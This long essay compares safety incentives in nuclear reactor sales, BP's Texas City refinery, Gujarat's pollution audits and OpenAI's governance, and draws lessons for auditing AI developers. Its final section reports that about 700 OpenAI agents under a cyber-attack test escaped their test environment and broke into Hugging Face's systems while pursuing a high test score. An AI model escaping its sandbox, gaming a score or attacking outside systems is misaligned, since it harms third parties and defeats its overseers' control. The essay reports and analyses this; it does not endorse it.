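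The dependence on 2008 and 2009 matters because half of the sales had taken place by 2001. If the new owners had quickly improved maintenance, the benefit should have been visible well before 2008. It may instead have built up slowly as they replaced equipment and changed working habits, or those two years may have been unusual.

Even so, Lei and Tsai reduced the estimated improvement in safety but did not report a decline. The evidence that the sales made reactors safer is weak, but there is also no sign that they caused the decline in safety that policymakers had feared, even though the plants were running more.

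The data can't show whether severe accidents became more likely. Suppose 50 sold reactors each ran for ten years, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident per reactor per year. The chance of at least one severe accident would be about 5 per cent, or about 10 per cent if the sales had doubled the risk. In both cases, the most likely outcome is no severe accident, which is what happened. Hausman assumes that minor incidents and the risk of a severe accident rise and fall together. This is plausible for faults that could start an accident, but less plausible for faults in the backup systems that would contain one.

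### Airlines, railways and British reactors

While the sales were under way, the NRC paid for a study of industries that had been deregulated earlier. Vicki Bier of the University of Wisconsin and her colleagues examined American airlines, American railways and British nuclear power. Their review, *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001), covers only economic deregulation, since safety rules stayed in force in all three.

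Airlines and railways had better safety records after deregulation than before. Railways increased their yearly spending on track nearly fivefold, partly because they could now abandon unprofitable routes, and derailments and collisions fell. One study found that airlines went longer between engine overhauls without having more engine failures. In Britain, competition made nuclear managers focus more on reliable equipment and the rules, because they wanted to avoid costly shutdowns.

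Bier and her colleagues attributed the safety record partly to factors other than deregulation. Aircraft technology had been improving for decades, the rail safety regulator was becoming more active, and subsidies protected Britain's nuclear operators from financial trouble. Evans, who reviewed rail restructuring in several countries, also found no evidence that it harmed safety, but noted that there were few studies.

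The Wisconsin review's main warning was about the speed of organisational change. Employment in the British electricity industry fell by roughly half in the five years after restructuring. Nuclear operators used many more contractors, and government inspectors doubted whether the operators still had enough experienced people to run the plants safely. In 1999 the inspectors began requiring advance approval for significant staffing changes. On American railways, safety problems followed the merger of Union Pacific and Southern Pacific. In *Prof studies nuclear safety in deregulated landscape* (Meiller, 2001), Bier said that rapid downsizing and mergers were a particular danger during the transition.

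Such damage can take a long time to appear. A plant that loses its most experienced staff may run normally for years, and because serious incidents are rare, an increase would be hard to notice quickly. The review also found signs that railway workers felt pressure not to report safety problems, and that some airlines had falsified maintenance records. Both would make a company's recorded conduct look better than it was.

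Financial weakness was also a warning sign. One study of airlines found no link between profits and safety, but a more extensive one found that less profitable carriers, especially small ones, had more accidents. Among railways, the link was strongest for those losing money. The NRC review's explanation is that a company close to bankruptcy may survive if it cuts corners and nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, it loses little, because it was probably going to fail anyway. An assessor judging a company by its incentives should therefore check whether it is running out of money, as well as whether it seeks profit.

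### Northeast Utilities: a ruinous risk that managers took anyway

Northeast Utilities, which ran the three-reactor Millstone plant in Connecticut, was not close to bankruptcy when it began to cut costs. MacAvoy and Rosenthal describe in *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities* how its managers kept cutting from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, despite resistance from employees, regulators and the public. In 1996 the NRC refused to let the reactors run until the company had fixed them. By May 1998 one reactor had been idle for more than 29 months and the others for about 26, according to the NRC. The company's power stations later went to auction.

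The NRC also proposed a fine of $2.1 million, the largest in its history, as Modern Power Systems reported in *NRC recommends $2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations*. A typical plant, making $120,000 an hour in profit, would earn that in less than 18 hours, so the shutdown was the larger penalty.

If Hausman's reasoning is right, the risk of a shutdown that could destroy Northeast Utilities should have deterred its managers. MacAvoy and Rosenthal argue that it didn't because shareholders, customers and the public carried most of the risk, while the managers carried the least and the board did not restrain them. They also ask whether the company had linked executives' pay to cutting costs. Northeast Utilities was a price-regulated utility at the time, so its failure is not evidence against the competitive owners who came later. But it shows that the prospect of a large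 loss to a company may not deter the people who run it.

Someone judging Millstone by its conduct would have had plenty of warning. In its letter about the fine, the NRC criticised an arrogant management style, discrimination against employees who reported safety problems, and repeated failures to correct clearly identified faults. The NRC had been lenient for years. According to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, the NRC had given Millstone 15 waivers from its safety rules since 1990, more than any other nuclear station had received.

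The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, investigated Millstone and two other troubled plants in *Nuclear Regulation* (1997). The GAO later wrote that the NRC had not acted aggressively at the three plants and that conditions there had worsened as a result. Managers who had seen the NRC tolerate problems for so long had some reason to expect that to continue.

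Shutdowns for regulatory reasons had historically caused less than 20 per cent of the industry's lost generating capacity, but in 1997, shortly before the reactor sales, they caused 38 per cent, according to figures in the NRC review. The new owners therefore bought their reactors soon after the NRC had shown that it would keep unsafe ones closed.

### Inspectors at every plant

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, where they observe the work every day. Visiting specialists check areas such as engineering, radiation protection and security. The basic inspection programme covers every plant, whoever owns it. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports about 2,165 hours of inspection per site per year in 2000 and 2,012 before the latest cuts. An owner who neglects maintenance has a fair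 chance of being caught and then losing far more than the maintenance would have cost.

The NRC is now reducing this programme, though the resident inspectors will stay. Its commissioners voted on 25 March 2026 for changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) gives the new total as 1,245 hours a year.

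The NRC justifies the cut by saying that reactors have become safer. The yearly number of events that could have led to an accident fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years, and since 2020 sudden reactor shutdowns have averaged about half their early-2000s level, despite a slight recent rise. But this improvement happened under the heavier inspection programme and may be partly due to it. Hausman warned that the findings on ownership might not hold if regulation became less strict, and the next decade may test this. The test will have to rely on events such as shutdowns and fires, because the NRC is also changing its rules so that inspectors document fewer minor violations, and the recorded number will probably fall even if nothing changes at the plants.

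Without inspectors who can close a plant, a competitive owner would still want to prevent faults that interrupt production, but would have much less reason to fix hidden ones. Similarly, AI developers' customers notice a faulty service but have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. The reactor sales are therefore a reason to trust a profit-seeking developer to fix faults that reduce its revenue, but not to prevent harm to other people unless an outsider can find the danger and halt sales of the product.

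## BP's Texas City refinery: good injury figures before an explosion

The studies of reactor sales used minor incidents as a proxy for the risk of a severe accident, assuming that the two rise and fall together. BP's managers made a similar assumption about workers' injuries at their oil refinery in Texas City, near Houston. By early 2005 the refinery's injury rate was a third of the industry average. On 23 March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

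The fullest account of the accident is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. At the Board's urging, BP also appointed an independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) covers how BP managed safety at all five of its American refineries, not the causes of the explosion. It draws on more than 700 interviews, a staff survey and technical reviews.

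The accident happened as operators restarted a unit after a month of maintenance. They were probably tired, having worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. For over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The tower's gauge, which covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm failed. The liquid overflowed, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, some of which stood close to the stack.

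### Slips and falls, leaks and explosions

Personal safety is about accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, such as falls, cuts and car crashes. The protections are fairly simple, and the worker at risk has some control over them. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy inside the equipment. It depends on many things most workers never see, including the design of relief valves, the testing of alarms and the inspection of pipes for corrosion, so a failure can kill people who followed every rule.

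BP's main safety measure was the number of recordable injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers. The official American version leaves out deaths, but BP counted each death as one more injury. At a site with 2,000 workers, a death would therefore raise the rate by 0.05, as much as a cut that needed stitches.

In July 2004, two months after a contractor died in a fall, the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that their injury rate was the best ever. In September hot water and steam killed two more workers.

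### Why the injury rate was convincing

The managers had reasons to care about this figure. Road accidents caused 70 per cent of deaths among BP's employees and contractors worldwide in 2003, so preventing ordinary accidents saved lives. Regulators required companies to report injuries, which let BP compare itself with its competitors. Injuries were also common enough to show a trend, whereas a refinery could go years without an explosion.

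There was also a theory behind relying on injury rates. Safety specialists generally believe that for every serious accident there are many more minor ones. If the same carelessness produced both, a site with fewer injuries would also be less likely to explode. According to BP's head of refinery safety, executives had considered stepping in further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

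The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, also gave too little attention to the risk of catastrophe. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. OSHA noted afterwards that the petrochemical industry had fewer recorded injuries than the rest of manufacturing, and promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing where to inspect. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that from 1995 until the Texas City explosion, federal inspectors made no planned inspections of the most thorough kind at any oil refinery.

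After three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, the company's own engineers concluded that measures such as days off work were a poor guide to process safety. They published this warning in 2004. One of the engineers was the process safety manager at Texas City.

### Other evidence that managers had or could have collected

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found a great deal of evidence that pointed the other way:

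| Evidence | The position before the explosion |
|---|---|
| Earlier releases | Eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack; across the site, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 |
| Earlier start-ups | In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over five years, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge |
| Maintenance | The refinery ranked 79th out of 82 in the country for the availability of its equipment |
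| Instruments | Managers knew before the start-up that the level gauge, a sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty |
| Internal audits | A 2003 audit called the condition of the site's equipment poor; a 2004 audit found that calculations for many relief valves had been missing for about ten years |
| Staff survey | In January 2005, consultants reported an unusual degree of fear of a catastrophe |

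The start-up records were the most relevant because they showed a milder form of the fault that occurred in the fatal start-up. The refinery's computers held the data, but operators did not report the high levels and managers did not review them. BP treated only two of the eight releases as safety incidents worth investigating, and three did not appear in any of its incident databases.

For the staff survey, a consulting firm called Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Workers told the consultants that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophic accidents. The refinery's leaders saw the findings and accepted them. The site's own safety plan of 15 March 2005 included a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that the year's safety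 performance so far might be the best ever.

### How budgets and bonuses shaped the evidence

The refinery had been short of money since before BP owned it. Its annual capital spending fell by 84 per cent between 1992 and 2000, first under Amoco and then under BP, after the two companies merged in 1999. That year BP told its refineries to cut their cash costs by 25 per cent. The head of one refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. It saved money partly by cutting safety meetings and some of the inspectors and engineers who would have noticed equipment deteriorating. In late 2004 BP asked for another 25 per cent off the next year's budget, and the head of Texas City won back less than half of that money.

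Bonuses rewarded the same priorities. Cost measures determined 50 per cent of the Texas City bonus and safety measures 10 per cent, and in 2003–04 the only safety measure was the injury rate. Baker and colleagues reported that safety typically counted for 30 per cent of the bonus at BP's refineries, but found that the bonuses gave managers no strong incentive to improve process safety. Under either weighting, staff could earn the safety part of their bonus while alarms went untested.

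One change to the bonus formula gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. Until 2003 the bonus also depended on whether staff completed process safety tasks, such as fixing problems found in audits. The completion rate was 95 per cent in 2002 and fell to 79 per cent in 2004, after BP dropped the measure. The process safety manager linked the fall to the change. The multitask model predicts such a fall, though tight budgets could also have caused it.

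Incentives also discouraged people from passing on bad news. In March 2004 a pipe burst and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. The year before, an inspector had recommended checking the pipework, but nobody checked it. BP's own investigators found that staff felt intimidated into meeting schedules and budgets, and that the site's incentives might encourage people to hide mistakes. Information was also lost when staff in London merged the refineries' reports into summaries. The 2004 summary for BP's chief executive praised progress on safety and left out the three major accidents at Texas City.

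The Telos consultants also noticed that managers could put off maintenance because the consequences might come later, when someone else was in charge. The refinery had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003. Private equity funds have a similar reason to neglect a nursing home's future, but BP expected to stay in business for decades, and its managers thought short-term because they changed jobs often. An assessor who looked only at who owned BP would have missed this problem.

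Incentives explain much of the blind spot, but not the differences between BP's refineries. In the Baker panel's 2006 survey, 54 per cent of operators at the Toledo refinery in Ohio disagreed that managers backed up their words on process safety with action, compared with 29 per cent at Texas City and 12 per cent at Cherry Point in Washington state. All three refineries had the same owner and broadly the same bonus scheme. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting had damaged process safety at Texas City, whereas the panel had too little information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety spending to save money.

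### Does the indicator share causes with the accident?

Texas City suggests a test for any safety indicator, which is whether the changes that would improve it would also make the feared accident less likely. The injury rate improves when workers hold handrails and wear seat belts, but those habits don't fix a badly calibrated gauge. The number of overfilled towers falls when gauges work, crews follow sound procedures and supervisors are present, all of which also prevent explosions.

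Many indicators share only some of their causes with the accident. Baker and colleagues believed that weak management systems lie behind most accidents of both kinds, so a high injury rate might well be a bad sign. A falling rate is harder to interpret. A site might have ten injuries a year, eight from careless behaviour and two from failing equipment. If a campaign against carelessness halves the injuries from behaviour while poor maintenance doubles those from equipment, total injuries fall by 20 per cent even though the equipment has become more dangerous. Texas City had a campaign of this kind, which produced 48,000 observations of people at work in 2004 but did not usually cover equipment or management.

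An indicator can also fail because people don't report what it is supposed to count. Between 2000 and 2005, Cherry Point reported about 295 near misses a year, and BP's refinery in Carson, California, reported about 36. Yet Carson had six major incidents in that period and Cherry Point had one, so judging the two sites by their near misses would probably have made the wrong one look safer. The panel suspected that some refineries were missing or not reporting many of their near misses.

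The same test applies to AI. One common measure is how often a model refuses harmful requests. This is a good measure of the risk of a novice getting help with a weapon by asking openly, because the training that produces the refusal also prevents the harm. It is a weaker guide to the risk from a skilled attacker who disguises the request, unless the testers disguise theirs too. It is almost no guide to the risk that a model does damage during an innocent task, since there is no harmful request to refuse.

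Counts of public incidents have the same weakness as the near-miss figures. A developer's count rises if it has more users, gets more press attention or is more willing to admit mistakes. Dividing by the number of users corrects only for the first of these. Many incidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information, may also have little in common with the causes of a catastrophe. A closer equivalent to the overfilled tower would be a safeguard failure, such as a developer's monitoring system missing a dangerous action.

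### Were the warnings clear only afterwards?

Warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight. The Texas City refinery covered 1,200 acres and had 29 oil refining units, and its managers constantly received reports about all of them. The process safety audits of 2001 and 2004 both examined the unit that later exploded, but none of their findings mentioned it. A 2002 study warned of a major accident, but the funding it proposed was mainly for infrastructure such as storage tanks and docks. Even the prediction that someone would be killed at the refinery could have referred to another fall rather than an explosion.

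The investigators also knew about the explosion when they reviewed more than 30,000 of BP's documents. No one searched as thoroughly at refineries that had not had a disaster, so it is hard to know how often warnings like these are not followed by one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) discusses Texas City alongside a fatal fire in 2022 at Toledo, where operators were so critical in 2006. But the fire came 16 years after the survey, which is too long for the survey to count as a successful prediction.

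Still, some of BP's managers saw that Texas City was more dangerous than the company's other refineries, which they could do without predicting which tower would overflow. In August 2004 the process safety manager showed colleagues that the site accounted for over 90 per cent of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year. In September a presentation to BP's refining leaders put it in the high-risk category. Hindsight may exaggerate how clearly the evidence pointed to one unit, but it can't explain these judgements, which people wrote down months before the explosion.

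A discovery at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, supports both sides. In March 2006 the panel's consultants found pressure building up between safety devices on a tower, which could have stopped its relief system from working. Operators had logged the problem for two years, and no accident had followed. But the consultants recognised the danger without needing an accident to reveal it, and BP promptly corrected the problem when they reported it.

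## Pollution audits in Gujarat: what changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

BP's injury rate was accurate but measured the wrong danger. Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were supposed to measure the pollution leaving each factory, which was the relevant danger, but they often reported false numbers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed who chose and paid the auditors. The auditors became much more truthful, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

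### An audit that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit three times a year, sample the air emissions and wastewater, and send its results to the factory and the regulator.

The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed science or engineering degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

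Audits were so cheap that many auditors probably weren't doing the work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors and factory managers told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to have the scheme abolished, arguing that the regulator ignored the reports.

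### Four changes at half the factories

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly picked 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom it had to accept. The fee came from a central pool and was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of an average audit and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings at the same spots and with the same methods. They typically came about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned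 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the college teams to a sample of factories under the old system to check how truthful the ordinary auditors were. The auditors had no warning of these visits, and the regulator never received the results. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of factories.

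### Too many readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns particulates, the fine solid and liquid particles in smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At factories under the old system, the two sets of readings looked like this:

| Particulate reading | Share of auditors' reports | Share of repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
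| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

Economists call the pile of reports just below the limit bunching. It is suspicious but doesn't prove that anyone lied, because factories might have cleaned their smoke just enough to pass, or the government might have set the limit at a level most factories could barely meet. In either case the repeat measurements would also have bunched just below the limit, but they were widely spread. Auditors even reported readings just below the limit for some very clean factories, probably because writing down a plausible number was cheaper than taking a sample. Such a reading kept the factory out of trouble and may have attracted less attention than a very low one.

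The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from a report that a factory had passed. Of every 100 factories, 41 were within the particulate limit, but auditors passed 93. Even if all 41 were among the 93, a factory that passed had only a 44 per cent chance of being within the limit, compared with 41 per cent for a factory picked at random.

Across all eight pollutants in the analysis, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 in 100 readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 in 100, but didn't end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just below the limit, while 14 per cent of the repeat measurements at the same group of factories fell in that range.

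Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 that were active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. A smaller comparison that also adjusts for each factory's true pollution finds a difference in the same direction, but with less certainty. So the improvement didn't come simply from bringing in more honest firms. Anyone who judged a firm by its qualifications, or by its good work under the new system, would have trusted its reports under the old system too much.

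### Only the dirtiest factories cleaned up

Average pollution at the factories under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) relative to the others. For one common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, from an average of 191, when the limit was 30. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network J-PAL, gives the overall reduction as 28 per cent.

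The evidence that factories became cleaner is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more honest. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, however, including those factories' histories of violations.

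The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the factories that improved were mostly far above the limits and remained above them. Factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in under 10 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit. Above ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent of cases.

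Honest reports therefore improved behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. If nobody can penalise an AI developer for a bad audit, the Gujarat experiment gives little reason to expect that a more honest auditor would make the developer safer.

### Which change made the auditors honest?

The experiment tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. There were too few factories to test the changes separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected them to work only in combination. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business despite the repeat measurements. If the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, an assigned auditor would have a reason to skip it. Without checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the factory.

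There is some weaker evidence on the separate parts. When auditors in the new system began to be paid for accuracy, reported pollution at the factories they audited rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. But all of these auditors became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have worked. The new fee was 21,000 rupees more than factories had been paying on average, but doing the job properly added about 26,000 rupees in travel, sampling and laboratory costs. A typical auditor could have made more by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings. The risk of being caught and losing future work must have mattered too.

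Studies elsewhere help to separate the effect of who pays an auditor from the effect of who chooses one. Short, Toffel and Hugill's *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. The study was not an experiment, so suppliers that pay for their own audits may really have fewer violations. Auditors also reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, which suggests that familiarity can weaken an audit whoever pays for it.

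Evidence on auditor choice comes from Italy, which in 2011 stopped letting mayors appoint the auditors of their towns' accounts and began assigning them at random. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found lasting improvements in towns' finances. The improvements were largest where auditors had been most at risk of falling under the mayor's influence. The reform reached towns at different times, which allowed the paper to use difference-in-differences and makes selection a less likely explanation.

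Governments have so far been more willing to end factories' choice of auditor than to stop factories paying the auditor. According to J-PAL, Gujarat has used software since 2015 to assign auditors at random across the state, but factories still pay a fixed fee. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the experiment, adds that academic auditors recheck the work. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment and leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also mention audits that a company itself assigns, so companies may keep some choice. A factory that pays a fixed fee to an auditor it didn't choose has much less influence than it had under the old arrangement, although the original experiment didn't test this version.

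### The case for letting the audited company pay

In most industries the audited company pays for the audit, and the results are not always as bad as they were in Gujarat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares safety and financial checks in six fields to see what AI companies could learn from them. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing, but the comparison includes many audits that failed.

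Having clients pay for their own testing works well when they need a true answer. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computer networks, and they want to hear about weaknesses because real attackers could exploit them. Product testing has other protections. The safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. In Europe, retailers and insurers ask manufacturers for proof of safety, and regulators test products themselves and order recalls, so a false pass can cost the manufacturer money. Owners of polluting factories in Gujarat had no such reason to want accurate audits, because the pollution mostly harmed other people.

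Financial auditors are paid by companies that would prefer good news. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing both fees if its audit was critical. After Enron collapsed, the United States restricted the consulting auditors could do for their clients and set up a body to inspect their work. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, and the inspectors have repeatedly complained of box-ticking and poor attention to detail.

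There are also practical arguments for letting the company choose its auditor. It can hire the specialist who best understands its systems, and it can keep an auditor who has spent months learning how they work. Duflo and colleagues accept that an auditor should stay for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. They also report some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. A good reputation therefore had some value there, but not enough to keep most reports honest.

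The alternatives also have problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers might pay, because they need accurate estimates of risk. But an insurer needs accurate estimates only of the losses it would cover, and a policy with a limit leaves other people to bear the cost of the largest disasters. A regulator or an industry body could run a fund paid for by a levy on every developer, but it would need enough expertise to choose good auditors. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one model. They cite the Gujarat experiment as one of the few pieces of evidence on the question and call for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

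### What a second team could check at an AI company

Gujarat's system depended on measuring the same thing twice. Parts of an AI audit could also be repeated. A second team could test whether a given version of a model refuses a set of dangerous requests, or whether a developer's monitoring system catches planted attacks, as long as the developer kept that version and gave the team access to it.

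Two honest experts may disagree about whether managers were right to release a model after a worrying test result, so a gap between their answers doesn't show that either is biased. Nobody can pay auditors for accuracy on this question without knowing the right answer. A second team could still check the facts behind the decision, such as whether the test took place before the release and whether the managers saw the result.

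A lenient auditor of AI developers would also be much harder to identify, because there are only a handful of developers and each would have only a few audits. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch between an auditor's reading and a repeat measurement is weak evidence of false reporting. The researchers in Gujarat could detect false reporting because they had more than 1,100 pairs of readings.

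Random assignment also works best when auditors are interchangeable. Any certified firm in Gujarat could take the required samples, whereas AI evaluators are few and often specialise, for example in deception by models or in biological risks. A random draw could therefore pick an evaluator with the wrong specialism. In Italy, random assignment brought larger benefits where the auditors had more expertise, so an independent but unqualified evaluator might achieve little. An outside body could avoid this problem by picking a suitable specialist for each audit, which would still take the choice away from the developer.

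Ending payments from developers wouldn't make evaluators fully independent. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may worry about losing access as well as future fees, and AI evaluators mostly see unreleased models only when the developer agrees. An evaluator the developer doesn't pay can still have a reason to soften its findings if the developer can shut it out next time.

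## OpenAI: legal powers to stop a release, and the record so far

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, and the company's managers supposedly can't choose who sits on it. Auditors in Gujarat became more honest once factories could no longer choose them. However, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and little is public about how the committee has used its power.

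### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26 per cent of the company's shares, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

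The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, not through its 26 per cent stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that this right is not exclusive. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) explains that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board.

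The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring and won concessions before allowing it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security matters, and not the financial interests of shareholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A contract must give the Safety and Security Committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve on that board.

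The memorandum also gave OpenAI a year to have another Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took up that role in September 2026. OpenAI defends the remaining overlap by saying that shared directors keep the mission and commercial success together and avoid "fragmented governance".

Some of the shared directors have business interests that could affect their judgement. Critics of OpenAI list several in the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that marks the company's first year under the agreement. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that is an OpenAI partner. Another director, Adam D'Angelo, holds shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The Foundation also has a financial interest, a stake that Not For Private Gain (2026) values at close to $200 billion. If delaying a model lowered the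 company's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper. In March 2026, the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, leaves the release decision with management. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone standing in for him decides. A model is therefore released unless the committee intervenes.

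The committee can step in only if it knows what is happening. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. In a 2026 court case between Elon Musk and Altman, Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety.

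The framework was also out of date. In September 2026 it still didn't mention the committee's power to stop a release. It also didn't set out safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, its highest level of danger, although OpenAI had said it would add them before any model reached that level. In August the company made a preliminary finding that its next model, Astra, might have critical capabilities for cyber attacks, and only then announced that it would update the framework.

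The best evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's testimony in the same court case. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. The reasons for the delays and their length are not public. The testimony is good evidence that the committee can delay a model when managers are willing to wait, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if they were unwilling.

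### November 2023: a decision the board couldn't enforce

OpenAI's board has had one open conflict with management. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed the board hard. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, so the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous model. But the episode does show that a board may be unable to use its legal powers effectively. The board had the right to dismiss its chief executive, but it could not make the dismissal last because people whose cooperation it needed refused to give it. This fits the 2024 argument that a board has little left to govern if staff and backers can leave.

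The committee's power to stop a release is probably easier to use than the power to remove a chief executive, because employees keep their jobs and their leader, and investors may lose only a few weeks of sales. The committee also has some legal backing that the 2023 board lacked, since California can now sue OpenAI if the company breaks the agreement. But the attorney general can't force the committee to use its power, and a committee that expected to lose a confrontation might never start one.

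### What the structure predicts

An assessor who knew all this about OpenAI's structure, but nothing about its conduct since the restructuring, would expect the committee to ask for short delays but rarely to block an important model. The directors who oversee the company mostly help to run it, and the Foundation gets richer as the company does. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also said the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

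If the theories of incentives are right, OpenAI's safeguards will be strongest in products, where customers notice failures, and weakest in internal work that nobody outside sees. The company will admit to problems mainly when others are about to reveal them, and it will go public as soon as it profitably can. Directors must consider only the mission on safety questions, which is a reason to soften these predictions, but the same directors decide how to apply that rule.

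### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyber attacks. The models were working as agents, able to take long series of actions without human help. They got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. No human had told them to do it, and they were mainly trying to get a good score on the test.

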